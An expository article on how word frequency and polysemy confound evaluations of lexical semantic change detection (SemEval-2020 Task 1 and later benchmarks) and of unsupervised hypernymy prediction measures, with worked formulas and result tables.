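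Neither of these figures is a very good test of frequency, though both make it look useless. In the binary task, the baseline's accuracy was 0.432 in English, 0.650 in Latin and 0.258 in Swedish. Those are the shares of target words that had changed, so labelling every word as changed would give the same results. The low average therefore probably comes from a badly placed cut-off rather than from frequency itself.

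In the graded task, the baseline subtracted plain frequencies, so the most common words could dominate the top of its ranking. The organisers' own balance check used logarithms, and the difference matters:

| Graded task | English | German | Latin | Swedish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best system on average | 0.422 | 0.725 | 0.412 | 0.547 |
| Frequency baseline | −0.217 | 0.014 | 0.020 | −0.150 |
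| Difference in log frequency | −0.29 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

In Latin, ranking the words by their difference in log frequency would have scored 0.39, and only seven of the 21 teams in the published ranking did better. With only 40 words, that correlation is imprecise (an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.63), but so are the teams' scores. So a frequency shortcut was available in Latin, even though the official baseline didn't capture it. The same rule would have done badly in English and no better than chance in German and Swedish, so it could not have produced a high average.

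One team, RPI-Trust, did use frequency change. Its system converted three features to probabilities and averaged them: the cosine distance between a word's two vectors, the change in its distances to its nearest neighbours, and the change in its frequency. The system came fourth in the binary task, at 0.660, and sixth in the graded task, at 0.427. In the graded task, it had the highest Latin score of any team, 0.462, but the lowest English and German scores among the top six. This is roughly what one would expect if the frequency feature helped only where frequency was informative, but it is only suggestive without a run that leaves the feature out.

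### The systems followed frequency anyway

The organisers then correlated each system's predictions with the same two frequency properties. Systems tended to predict more change for words with a low minimum frequency and for words that had become much more or less common. For a range of systems, the correlations exceeded 0.8. The paper illustrates this with Swedish, where the correlations in the gold ranking were −0.13 for minimum frequency and 0.00 for frequency change, and reports similar tendencies in the other languages. *Post-Evaluation Data for SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) contains the plots for each team, all the submissions and the gold scores.

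Matching weakened the relation between frequency and the gold labels, but it could not change how the systems worked. On this benchmark, a frequency bias mostly lowers a system's score. If a system's Swedish predictions correlate at 0.8 with frequency change, and the gold ranking doesn't correlate with it at all, the system can't score higher than √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The best Swedish score of any team was 0.604, so a strongly biased system could, in principle, still have finished near the top.

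The bias was stronger in static embeddings, which give a word one vector per period, than in contextual ones. Schlechtweg and colleagues think this is probably because the contextual models had learned from other text, which limited the influence of word counts in the test corpora. Static embeddings still did better, averaging 0.329 in the graded task against 0.258 for contextual ones, and all the top systems used them. Since frequency hardly predicted the gold ranking outside Latin and English, these systems must have got most of their score from something else. The obvious explanation is real change in meaning, but polysemy may also have contributed, since the organisers had not balanced the words for it.

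Word frequency may have affected the best system in the graded task through its distance measure. The system compared vectors by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between their end points, instead of cosine distance. The two measures can rank words differently only if the vectors differ in length, and a vector's length depends partly on its word's frequency. The system scored 0.527, slightly higher than the 0.503 of a nearly identical system that used cosine distance.

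### Where one system's bias came from

One team, Kaiser, Schlechtweg and colleagues (2020), investigated its own system's bias in *IMS at SemEval-2020 Task 1*. The team trained word2vec on one period, then started training on the other from the resulting vectors. A word's vector should move if its contexts have changed and stay roughly in place otherwise. This avoids rotating one set of vectors onto another. Hamilton and colleagues had relied on a similar step to avoid a frequency effect.

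Kaiser and colleagues found that vector initialization, which starts training on the second corpus with the vectors from the first, introduced its own frequency effect. Each occurrence of a word in the second corpus updates its vector, so common words had more chances to move from their starting points and seemed to change more. Sampling noise has the opposite effect, making rare words seem to change more. The correlation between distance and frequency grew with the number of dimensions in the vectors, and as it grew, the system's scores fell. The two other ways of making the vectors comparable, rotation and training on both periods together, held up much better as dimensions increased.

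The team then altered the corpora so that every target word occurred exactly 200 times, leaving out words rarer than that. The bias disappeared completely, which is strong evidence that differences in frequency between target words caused it. Pairing each changed word with a control doesn't remove those differences, because frequency can still vary from pair to pair. More passes through the training text also reduced the bias when the vectors had few dimensions, though the team could not explain why.

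The system came eighth in the competition's graded task, with an average of 0.37. Tuning it for each language afterwards raised the average to 0.58, higher than the winning 0.527. But the team chose the settings that scored best on the gold labels, which were public by then, so the 0.58 isn't comparable with the winning score.

### How later datasets chose their words

Several later benchmarks, in languages including Russian, Norwegian (NorDiaChange) and Chinese, follow the same general plan but vary in how they choose words. Zamora-Reina, Bravo-Marquez and Schlechtweg (2022), in *LSCDiscovery*, explain that the Russian competition RuShiftEval also paired words this way. About half of its 111 nouns had changed or were suspected of having changed, and the rest resembled them in frequency. The Italian competition DIACR-Ita took all 18 of its words from an etymological dictionary.

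LSCDiscovery, a Spanish competition, used almost no matching. Teams ranked all 4,385 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that were common enough in both a corpus from 1810 to 1906 and one from 1994 to 2020. They didn't know which words would be scored. The organisers had annotated 100 of them, 15 chosen from dictionaries and expert advice and 85 drawn at random. They dropped 20 on which annotators disagreed too much, set aside 20 for development and scored the systems on the other 60.

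Because its words were selected at random, this is a better test of how closely frequency is related to semantic change in ordinary vocabulary. The frequency baseline, this time using logarithms, had a correlation of 0.092 with the gold ranking, hardly better than random guessing at 0.064. The best system, which used contextual embeddings, reached 0.735. In Spanish, at least, a change in a word's frequency was a poor guide to whether its meaning had changed. However, the baseline measured only changes in frequency, and the SemEval systems had also tended to rank rare words higher. A baseline that ranked words from rarest to most common would have tested that second shortcut.

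The binary results need more care. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of words labelled "changed" that really had changed) with recall (the share of changed words that the system found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The frequency baseline had a precision of 0.5 but a recall of only 0.143, for an F1 of 0.222. It did badly mainly because it labelled so few words as changed, so it is very easy to beat. Labelling every word as changed gives a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.636. The best system's F1 was 0.716, only 0.08 higher.

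Contextual systems also won the Russian competition, while static embeddings won the Italian one. The weaker frequency bias of contextual models in 2020 therefore does not explain in general which systems score higher, and the competitions differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of frequency bias.

### The 2026 critique

SemEval-2020 Task 1 is probably still the most influential benchmark for semantic change. Besides objecting to how it derives gold labels, Phan-Tat and colleagues found problems in its text and word lists. They consider it a useful but partial test.

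Some of the problems directly affect word counts. Software converted many of the texts from scans and often misread words. In 100 lines from each Swedish period, Phan-Tat and colleagues counted 212 misread words in the earlier text and 90 in the later one. In German, the later text had more, with 68 compared to 2 in the earlier one. When software misreads a word, that occurrence is missing from the word's count. If this happens more often in one period than in the other, the word's frequency will seem to have changed when it hasn't, and the organisers may have matched the word with the wrong control.

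The English word lists specify a part of speech, because many English words changed only as nouns or only as verbs. But the benchmark's part-of-speech tags are often wrong. In a sentence about sailing round an island "without landing", "landing" is recorded as the noun "land", and elsewhere "facing" is recorded as the noun "face". Phan-Tat and colleagues tested their own models on one version of the data that kept the benchmark's tags and dictionary forms, and on another that mostly followed a modern parser. All the models scored higher on the first version. Since the gold labels come from sentences selected with the benchmark's tags, part of the advantage may come from using the same mistaken tags.

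They also found what they consider a missed change. The German noun "Seminar" has the binary label "unchanged" and ranks 39th of 48 in degree of change, but they saw strong evidence that its meaning had moved from a university department to a course. A system that detected this change would lose points.

Even with perfect labels, the word lists are too short to distinguish systems that score similarly. Phan-Tat and colleagues estimate that the margin of error for accuracy reaches 14 to 18 percentage points, depending on the language. They also point out that choosing among a few dozen preselected words is a different task from finding changed words in a whole vocabulary.

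On frequency bias, the critique repeats the organisers' finding that some correlations exceeded 0.8 and recommends that future competitions guard against such shortcuts. It gives no new measurements, so its evidence is limited to the systems of 2020. Researchers have since used the benchmark to evaluate quite different systems. XL-LEXEME (2023) is a contextual model pretrained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) uses frame semantics, which describes words by the kinds of situation they evoke, and its features are easy for linguists to inspect. The 2020 results suggest that contextual models will have less frequency bias, but the study of scientific terms by Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn shows that distances between contextual vectors can still correlate strongly with growth in a word's use. A high score on SemEval's matched words doesn't show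 whether a newer system has the bias, but researchers can use its predictions to check, because the gold scores and the texts needed to count the words are public.

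## Why matching words on frequency does not remove the problem

Matching changed words with stable words of similar frequency weakens the link between frequency and the gold labels, but it does not reduce a system's tendency to follow frequency. How much that tendency still affects the score depends on how well the matching worked.

### What a biased system can score

Let p be a system's predictions, g the gold scores and f frequency. Let r(pf) be the correlation between predictions and frequency, with r(pg) and r(gf) defined in the same way. The system's score is r(pg), and the other two correlations limit it, as they did for the six invented words. We can derive the limits by treating each ranking as a vector.

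1. Number the words by rank, subtract the average rank and scale the resulting vector to length 1. The Spearman correlation of two rankings is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
2. Split the predictions into a part along the frequency vector and a part perpendicular to it: p = r(pf) f + √(1 − r(pf)²) u, where u has length 1. In the same way, g = r(gf) f + √(1 − r(gf)²) v.
3. Multiply the two. The terms that combine f with u or v are zero, which leaves

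r(pg) = r(pf) r(gf) + c √((1 − r(pf)²)(1 − r(gf)²))

Here c is the cosine between u and v. It is a partial correlation, which measures how well the predictions agree with the gold scores after controlling for frequency. Since c lies between −1 and 1, the lowest possible score is at c = −1 and the highest is at c = 1.

In SemEval-2020 Task 1, some systems' predictions correlated with frequency at more than 0.8. Suppose a system's predictions correlate with frequency change at 0.8 in every language.

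| Test set | r(gf) | Lowest score | Score if c = 0 | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German, Swedish | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Latin | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| English | −0.29 | −0.81 | −0.23 | 0.34 |

In Latin, this system's expected score would be about 0.31 if frequency were its only relevant information, and only nine of the 21 teams in the published ranking scored higher. In English, it could not score above 0.34 even with perfect information about everything except frequency, while the best team scored 0.436.

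The same bias can therefore help in one language and hurt in another. We can compare the biased system with one that ignores frequency, setting c to 0.5 for both so that they are equally good at everything else.

| Test set | Biased system | Unbiased system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German, Swedish | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Latin | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| English | 0.06 | 0.48 |

Good matching helps by putting the unbiased system ahead. But the biased system's score of 0.30 could equally come from an unbiased system with a c of 0.30, and the two systems would behave very differently on ordinary vocabulary. Because the biased system's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with frequency, frequency accounts for 64% of the variance in that ranking, whichever words it ranks.

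A high score on well-matched words limits the bias but still leaves room for a strong one. The system with the best average score reached 0.725 in German, where r(gf) was 0.00, so the correlation between its predictions and frequency change can't have been higher than √(1 − 0.725²), or about 0.69.

### Zero correlation in 31 words

The Swedish list has only 31 words, so its correlation of 0.00 is a rough estimate. Phan-Tat and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty of such correlations with Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

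z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

To get an approximate 95% interval for a correlation, one applies Fisher's z-transformation, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts back. A system with a correlation of 0.5 on the 37 English words has an interval from 0.21 to 0.71. For a correlation of zero on 31 words, the standard error is 1/√28, or 0.189, and the interval runs from −0.35 to 0.35.

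This uncertainty doesn't loosen the limits in the first table, because frequency change did not help on those 31 words, whether through careful matching or luck. The uncertainty does weaken any conclusion that the matching procedure works, or that frequency change and semantic change are unrelated in Swedish. Another 31 words chosen in the same way could easily have a correlation of 0.3 between the two, which would give the biased system a score of 0.24 from its bias alone.

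The correlation of 0.39 between frequency and graded change in Latin could also be due to chance. If the true correlation were zero, about one in 80 lists of 40 words would give a value that far from it. But the organisers report eight such correlations, so the chance that at least one would be that extreme is closer to one in ten. Either way, the shortcut was present in the list the teams had to rank.

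### Pairs that lose a member

Matching on frequency works only while both words in each pair stay in the dataset. If a changed and a stable word both occur 10,000 times, and another changed and stable word both occur 100 times, frequency can't be used to tell which words changed. If the common changed word and the rare stable word are then removed, frequency separates the remaining two perfectly.

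The SemEval organisers broke up some pairs when they dropped words that were hard to judge. In the final Swedish list, eight words count as changed and 23 as stable, so at least 15 stable words cannot be paired with a changed word. By the same calculation, at least 14 words in German, 12 in Latin and five in English have no partner from the other group.

The words dropped from a benchmark may not be a random sample. In the Spanish competition, the 20 words that Zamora-Reina and colleagues dropped because annotators disagreed had an average graded change score of 0.18, compared with 0.37 for the 60 words they kept. Removing the hard words therefore also removed words that had changed less on average. If the same happens in a matched benchmark, it will lose more of the stable words than of the changed words they were matched with.

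### Which frequency to match

"Frequency" can mean a word's count in either period, the lower of the two counts, or the change between them, and each can be plain or logarithmic. Suppose one word rises from 10 to 40 occurrences per million and another from 1,000 to 1,100. The second has the larger plain difference, 100 against 30, but the first has the larger difference in base-10 logarithms, 0.60 against 0.04. This is how frequency change in the same Latin words could have a correlation with graded change of 0.02 when measured as a plain difference and 0.39 when measured as a logarithmic one. Matching words on one version of frequency does not guarantee that they match on another, and nobody knows in advance which version a system will follow.

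Matching can also fail for pretrained models. A contextual model has usually learned from a large body of other text, where words that are equally common in the benchmark may differ in frequency. The organisers counted words only in the benchmark's own corpora. They found that contextual predictions follow those counts less closely, but this does not show whether the predictions follow frequency in the pretraining text.

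Pretraining does not remove the influence of the benchmark's word counts either. In *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings*, Card (2023) further trained BERT, a contextual model, on the benchmark's text. He then hid each occurrence of a word, collected the model's five most likely substitutes and compared the substitutes from the two periods. For English, the change scores were strongly related to word frequency.

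Card then corrected the scores. He compared each target word with random background words whose frequency was within a factor of two of the target's, and replaced its score with the share of them that scored no higher. This reduces r(pf), which matching does not. Because the correction compares words by overall frequency, a bias towards words whose frequency changed could remain. The correction can also remove too much. Annotators had ranked "ounce" eleventh of the 37 English words, but it came last after the correction, and Card thinks his method may have missed a real change. If r(pf) is zero, a method's highest possible score is √(1 − r(gf)²). That is 1 on perfectly matched words but 0.92 on the Latin list, where some of the relation between frequency and change may be real.

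### Polysemy was not matched

The organisers matched words on part of speech and frequency but not on polysemy. Schlechtweg and colleagues later correlated the gold labels with each word's number of senses, using the lower of its counts from the two periods.

| | Binary labels | Graded scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| German | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Latin | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Swedish | 0.45 | 0.75 |

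The graded correlations average 0.63, above the winning score of 0.527, so ranking the words by sense count alone would have won the graded task. No team could have done this, because the count appears to come from the same annotated clusters as the gold scores. A dictionary count would be a rougher substitute, and Hamilton and colleagues point out that dictionaries disagree about how many senses words have.

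Matching words on frequency does little to equalise their polysemy (number of senses). In *Slangvolution*, Keidar, Opedal and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.35 between log frequency and log number of senses for 200 English words, so frequency accounts for about 12% of the variation in polysemy.

### How much of the polysemy correlation is built in

Some of the correlation follows from the scoring formula. The graded score is the distance between a word's sense shares in two samples of uses. If annotators find only one sense, its share is 1 in both samples and the score is zero. If they find several, the shares will differ slightly between the samples even when the word has not changed.

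One can estimate the size of this effect. When the shares p and q are similar, with average m, the square of the graded score is approximately

G² ≈ Σ (p − q)² / (8 m ln 2)

With n uses from each period and no real change, (p − q)² averages 2m(1 − m)/n. Adding this up over k senses gives an average G² of (k − 1)/(4n ln 2). The average score itself is a little below the square root of that. For a word whose senses are all reasonably common, it comes to:

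| Number of senses | 100 uses per period | 30 uses per period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

These numbers are small, but the average gold score in Swedish was only 0.16, and Spearman correlation uses only rank order. Among words that have not changed, sampling alone tends to rank those with four senses above those with one. Clustering errors add to this effect, because a spurious cluster raises both the sense count and the graded score.

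Sampling can't fully explain the correlation with polysemy. If it did, the correlation should be strongest in Latin, which had the smallest samples (30 uses per period), but it is weakest there. The binary labels also correlate with polysemy, even though they ignore small fluctuations. Part of the drop from 0.75 to 0.45 in Swedish occurs because a label that marks eight of 31 words can't have a correlation above about 0.76 with a ranking without ties.

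There are also good reasons to expect a real relation between polysemy and semantic change. A word with several senses can shift its use among them, as "Eintagsfliege" did, and the graded score is meant to measure such shifts. Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2020), in *Simulating Lexical Semantic Change from Sense-Annotated Data*, stress that polysemy results from earlier semantic change. A word that has gained senses before may be more likely to gain others.

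Keidar and colleagues tested for causal links among polysemy, frequency and semantic change. They took their sense counts from dictionaries, so clustering errors could not affect both the counts and the measure of change. They measured how 100 slang words and 100 ordinary words had changed on Twitter between 2010 and 2020, then used an algorithm that looks for variables that remain related when others are held constant. They found that polysemy affected frequency, but found no effect of either on semantic change. This counts against a strong law linking either one to semantic change, though ten years is a short time for meanings to change, and with 200 words the tests could have missed a modest effect.

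### Whether the systems used it

The organisers expected the systems' predictions to correlate with polysemy, because the gold scores did. In almost all cases the correlation was lower than for the gold scores, and for Latin and some English results it was negative. They concluded that the systems were only moderately biased towards polysemy.

Because the German gold scores correlate with polysemy at 0.73, even a moderate bias toward polysemy can raise a system's score considerably. If a system's predictions correlate with polysemy at 0.4, polysemy alone contributes 0.4 × 0.73, or 0.29, to its score. For comparison, static embeddings averaged 0.329 in the graded task. But a low correlation with polysemy does not in itself make a system better, since a system that measured change perfectly would correlate with polysemy at 0.73, and one whose predictions were unrelated to polysemy could not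 score above 0.68.

The choice of distance measure may matter here. Kutuzov and Giulianelli (2020), in *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, tested three measures for contextual embeddings, and two worked best. One averages a word's vectors in each period and compares the two averages. The other averages the distances between every earlier use and every later use, which biases it towards polysemous words. Suppose a word has two equally common senses in both periods, and vectors are at distance 0 within a sense and 1 between senses. The first measure finds no change because the two averages are the same. The second gives 0.5 because half of the pairs combine different senses, whereas it gives 0 for an unchanged word with one sense.

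*Contextualized language models for semantic change detection* (Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid, 2022) lists the scores for these two measures with ELMo, an early contextual model.

| | English | German | Latin | Swedish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold correlation with polysemy | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Distance between averages | 0.254 | 0.740 | 0.360 | 0.252 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.605 | 0.560 | −0.113 | 0.569 |

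The pairwise measure does much better in English and Swedish, where polysemy predicts the gold ranking well, and fails in Latin, where polysemy is a poor predictor. German does not fit this pattern. Kutuzov and Giulianelli linked the difference to how the gold scores were distributed in each test set, which may be the better explanation. Keidar and colleagues also used a pairwise measure and still found no link between a word's number of dictionary senses and its change in meaning.

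Even so, pairwise distances are worth checking for sensitivity to polysemy, because they did well in later competitions, including in the best system in the Spanish one. Annotators in that competition rated how unrelated a word's earlier and later uses were. Their average rating, the human equivalent of a pairwise distance, correlated at 0.92 with graded change. When the two measures are this close, a benchmark can hardly distinguish a system that detects change from one that detects variety of meaning.

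### Simulated change

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by creating the changes themselves. They usually replace one word with another in part of the text, so that the second word acquires the first one's meaning. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (2024) does this with 46 English target words. It draws both "periods" from the same modern text and varies the degree of change by varying the number of replacements. Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde object that earlier work mostly merged unrelated words. Real new senses usually resemble old ones, so the simulated changes are too easy to detect.

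Simulated shifts can also be confounded with frequency. Liu, Medlar and Głowacka (2021), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Semantic Shifts using Contextual Word Embeddings*, drew two samples from one year of a football forum and inserted 500 shifts by copying sentences that contained a "donor" word and replacing it with an "acceptor" word. The more meaning an acceptor gained, the more often it occurred. In a regression on standardised variables, this gain in frequency was by far the strongest predictor of detection, with a coefficient of 10.7, against −1.52 for the acceptor's final frequency. They took this as a sign that their test responds to semantic change, but in this design the amount of change and the gain in frequency are the same quantity. The unshifted words provide better evidence, because sampling had changed the frequency of about 1,200 of them by at least half, yet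 at least 96% of the top 177 detections in every run were genuine.

Synthetic sentences offer more control over counts and senses, but may differ from real text in other ways. In *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), human ratings of synthetic examples for ten words averaged 4.55 for sense accuracy and 4.35 for naturalness, but only 3.58 for register. If one period contained more synthetic text than the other, a model could use style as a shortcut.

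Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde used real sentences and real senses from SemCor, an English corpus in which annotators have marked the senses of more than 200,000 words. For each word they wanted to change, they randomly divided its senses into two groups and put the sentences for each group in a different half of the corpus. If "plant" has two uses as a living thing in one half and three as a factory in the other, its graded score is 1. They split the remaining sentences at random. A random split of the same five uses of "plant" gives a score of 0.14, even though no change was intended.

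The resulting test set has 148 words, and its gold scores correlate with both polysemy and frequency change because of how the splitting works. Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde therefore advised researchers to report a baseline for each. The frequency baseline scored 0.120 and the polysemy baseline 0.349. The models averaged 0.159, and the best reached 0.451.

If polysemy replaces frequency in the formula for r(pg) and c is zero or negative, the score can't exceed the product of the two correlations with polysemy, and so can't exceed the baseline. The best model's score of 0.451 is above the baseline, so it must reflect something besides polysemy, at least on those 148 words, though that could be frequency. A score below the baseline is much harder to interpret. A system that ignores polysemy entirely and has a c of 0.35 would score 0.33, below the baseline, but it would measure change better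 than a system that scores 0.34 by counting senses.

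## Predicting the more general word by choosing the more frequent one

The SemEval organisers could weaken the link between frequency and semantic change by choosing their words carefully. But general words tend to be more common than specific ones, so when a benchmark requires systems to choose the more general of two words, picking the more common one will often be correct unless the designers deliberately seek out exceptions.

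In hypernymy prediction, a system receives two words, such as "fish" and "cod", and picks the hypernym, the more general one. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. Hypernymy detection is a separate task, in which the system classifies whether two words have this relation at all, as "cat" and "animal" do but "wheel" and "car" don't. Prediction only requires comparing how general the two words are, so a system can rate each word's generality separately, whereas detection requires information about how the words are related.

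### Two ideas about general words

Most unsupervised methods, which use ordinary text and no labelled examples, rely on one of two ideas. According to the distributional inclusion hypothesis, a general word occurs in most of the contexts where a specific word occurs, and in others as well. People fry both cod and fish, but they also keep fish in tanks. WeedsPrec measures how far the contexts of one word x fall within those of another word y:

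WeedsPrec(x, y) = (x's counts in contexts that y shares) / (all of x's counts)

If WeedsPrec(x, y) is greater than WeedsPrec(y, x), the method picks y as the hypernym. Suppose the two fish words have these (invented) counts of neighbouring words:

| | catch | fry | batter | swim | tank | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cod | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| fish | 40 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

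They share "catch" and "fry", so WeedsPrec(cod, fish) is 7/10, or 0.7, and WeedsPrec(fish, cod) is 60/100, or 0.6. The method correctly picks "fish".

A second measure, invCL, also rewards the general word for having contexts that the specific word lacks:

cde(x, y) = Σ min(x_f, y_f) / Σ x_f

invCL(x, y) = √( cde(x, y) × (1 − cde(y, x)) )

Here x_f is the number of times x occurs with context f. For "cod" and "fish", the smaller counts from each context add up to 7, so cde(cod, fish) is 0.7 and cde(fish, cod) is 0.07. invCL(cod, fish) is therefore 0.81, and invCL(fish, cod) is 0.14.

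The other idea, the distributional informativeness hypothesis, is that general words occur in less informative contexts. Entropy measures how evenly a word's occurrences are spread over its neighbours:

H(w) = −Σ p(f|w) log₂ p(f|w)

It is 0 bits if a word always has the same neighbour and 3 bits if it has eight equally likely ones. SLQS Row compares the entropies of the two words directly. The original SLQS, which Santus and colleagues introduced in *Chasing Hypernyms in Vector Spaces with Entropy*, instead takes each word's most strongly associated contexts and finds their median entropy E:

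SLQS(x, y) = 1 − E(x)/E(y)

A positive SLQS value means that y is the hypernym. "Bark" goes with few nouns and "eat" with many. If the median entropy is 6 bits for the contexts of "dog" and 8 bits for those of "animal", SLQS is 1 − 6/8, or 0.25, and the method picks "animal".

The inclusion hypothesis, that a hypernym's contexts include its hyponym's, fails when people choose a specific word to suit a specific context. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, point out that hardly anyone writes "the vertebrate barks" or "the mammal arrested the thieves", though both may be true. They also tested the reverse hypothesis, that the hyponym's contexts include the hypernym's, but the results were inconsistent.

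### How frequency gets into the formulas

Suppose two words have the same meaning and the same ten equally likely neighbours, and each occurrence has one neighbour. One word occurs 5 times and the other 500. The common word has almost certainly occurred with all ten neighbours, so WeedsPrec(rare, common) is 1. The rare word has occurred with only 41% of them on average (1 − 0.9⁵), so WeedsPrec(common, rare) is about 0.41. WeedsPrec therefore labels the common word as the hypernym, although neither is more general. SLQS Row gives the same wrong result, because the rare word's entropy is at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, while the common word's is close to 3.32.

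With plain counts, invCL is tied to frequency even more tightly. The sum of the smaller counts is the same in both directions. Call it M, and let Nx and Ny be the total counts of the two words. Then invCL(x, y) is greater than invCL(y, x) exactly when

(M/Nx)(1 − M/Ny) > (M/Ny)(1 − M/Nx)

When we multiply this out, M²/(NxNy) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving M/Nx > M/Ny, or Ny > Nx. The shared contexts affect only the size of the score, so as long as there is at least one, invCL always picks the word with more neighbours in total, which is nearly always the more frequent one.

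The original SLQS is less exposed to frequency effects because it doesn't use the entropy of the word itself. Frequency could still affect it indirectly, since a rare context word can't have high entropy either.

### What word counts score

Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde compared these four methods with two simple baselines in *More than just Frequency?*. One picks the more frequent word as the hypernym, and the other picks the shorter word. They counted words and their neighbours within ten words on either side, in web corpora of about 1.9 billion words for English and 880 million for German. The test pairs were nouns from WordNet, its German counterpart GermaNet and four smaller English benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

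| | WordNet | GermaNet | BLESS | EVALution | Lenci/Benotto | Weeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 106,397 | 102,714 | 1,337 | 606 | 1,747 | 1,117 |
| Word length | 47.26 | 56.14 | 23.19 | 34.86 | 52.42 | 44.76 |
| Word frequency | 73.19 | 73.66 | 62.30 | 68.96 | 76.48 | 76.63 |
| WeedsPrec | 72.22 | 74.01 | 57.52 | 64.22 | 77.02 | 74.22 |
| invCL | 72.97 | 73.92 | 63.05 | 68.86 | 76.48 | 76.45 |
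| SLQS Row | 71.82 | 74.40 | 58.56 | 55.91 | 71.27 | 72.43 |
| SLQS | 65.05 | 70.38 | 71.80 | 59.63 | 62.66 | 65.71 |

The WordNet and GermaNet columns leave out compounds such as "lapdog", which are nearly always longer and rarer than their hypernyms. On these compounds, choosing the more frequent word scored 92.81% in English and 98.78% in German.

Only SLQS beat frequency by a percentage point or more on any of the six test sets, and it did so only on BLESS. As expected from the algebra, invCL scored within a point of frequency on all six.

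In *Characterising Measures of Lexical Distributional Similarity*, Weeds, Weir and McCarthy (2004) tried to predict which noun was more general in each of 20,415 pairs. Choosing the more frequent noun was correct for 70% of the pairs, and comparing how well each noun's contexts covered the other's was correct for 71%. They took this as evidence that frequency, breadth of context and generality of meaning are linked.

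Herbelot and Ganesalingam (2013), in *Measuring semantic content in distributional vectors*, expected a measure of information to do better than frequency. They measured how far a word's neighbours differed from the usual mix of words in the corpus, expecting a larger difference for more specific words. This measure was right on 79.4% of 1,279 pairs and frequency on 80.8%, a difference that was not significant. They had reason to expect an improvement, since frequency has clear exceptions, such as "time", which is more frequent than "thing" in their corpus but less general. But their measure failed on "beer" and "beverage", because "beverage" has very distinctive neighbours, such as "food", "wine" and "coffee". For "jewelry", the most heavily weighted neighbour was "mental", because of an album called *Mental Jewelry*.

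BLESS is the only benchmark where a method clearly beat frequency, but it is an odd test. Its designers started from 200 concrete nouns such as "goldfish" and added related words to each. The portion that Shwartz and colleagues used for testing had 1,185 hypernym pairs but only 129 different hypernyms, many of them very general, such as "animal" and "object". A method that handles those few words well will do well on BLESS. Shwartz and colleagues found that measures of generality did well on BLESS but struggled on the Weeds benchmark, whose hypernyms are more varied and specific.

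Word length is also a shortcut in BLESS. Picking the shorter word scored 23.19%, so picking the longer one could score up to 76.81% (less if some pairs tie), which is higher than any result in the BLESS column.

### The same decisions and the same mistakes

Two methods with equal accuracy might still succeed on different pairs, so Bott and colleagues also compared individual decisions. They used the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of pairs on which two methods pick the same word, whether or not it is correct. Two methods that were each right 73% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree by chance on about 61% of pairs (0.73² + 0.27²). They found that WeedsPrec, invCL and SLQS Row agreed very closely with frequency and with one another, but SLQS and word length did not.

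They then sorted the WordNet pairs by the hypernym's frequency minus the hyponym's and divided them into ten equal groups. In the first seven, the hypernym was always the more frequent word, and WeedsPrec, invCL and SLQS Row were almost perfect. In the eighth, some hyponyms were more frequent, and accuracy fell. In the last two, the same three methods were mostly wrong. The frequency baseline shows this pattern by definition, but in the other three methods it is strong evidence of frequency bias, because a method that detected generality in some other way would not be expected to start failing just where hyponyms become the more frequent words.

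SLQS did worse than frequency in the first seven groups and better in the last two. Bott and colleagues conclude that SLQS makes correct predictions where the others go wrong. It does, but random guessing would also correct about half of frequency's mistakes, and word length, which is close to useless on WordNet overall, corrected many of them too. Better evidence for SLQS is that it scored well above 50% on every test set while making different decisions from frequency.

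Shwartz and colleagues were surprised to find that vectors of raw counts often worked well in detection tests, even though PPMI usually does better in tests of word similarity. This may be because information about frequency helps identify general words, and PPMI removes much of it.

### Degrees of membership

Frequency is much worse at predicting how good an example of a category something is. In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, the degree to which one thing is a type of another, for 2,616 pairs of words. "Mammal" scored 10.0 as a type of "animal", "reader" 7.43 as a type of "person", and "dinner" 4.85 as a type of "food". Agreement between raters was high, at about 0.85.

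Vulić and colleagues took 940 true hypernym pairs with ratings of at least 7 and tested both tasks on them.

| | Direction, all pairs | Direction, verbs | Correlation with ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | 76.0% | 63.6% | 0.089 |
| WeedsPrec | 70.0% | 72.6% | −0.072 |
| SLQS | 74.7% | 83.5% | 0.088 |

Frequency predicted direction best overall, but not for the 121 verb pairs. None of the three measures correlated strongly with the ratings, partly because all 940 selected pairs were rated between 7 and 10, which leaves little variation to predict. On the full set, frequency reached a correlation of 0.268, or 0.279 when the method also required some similarity between the words. Both figures were far below human agreement but above WeedsPrec (0.162) and SLQS (0.225).

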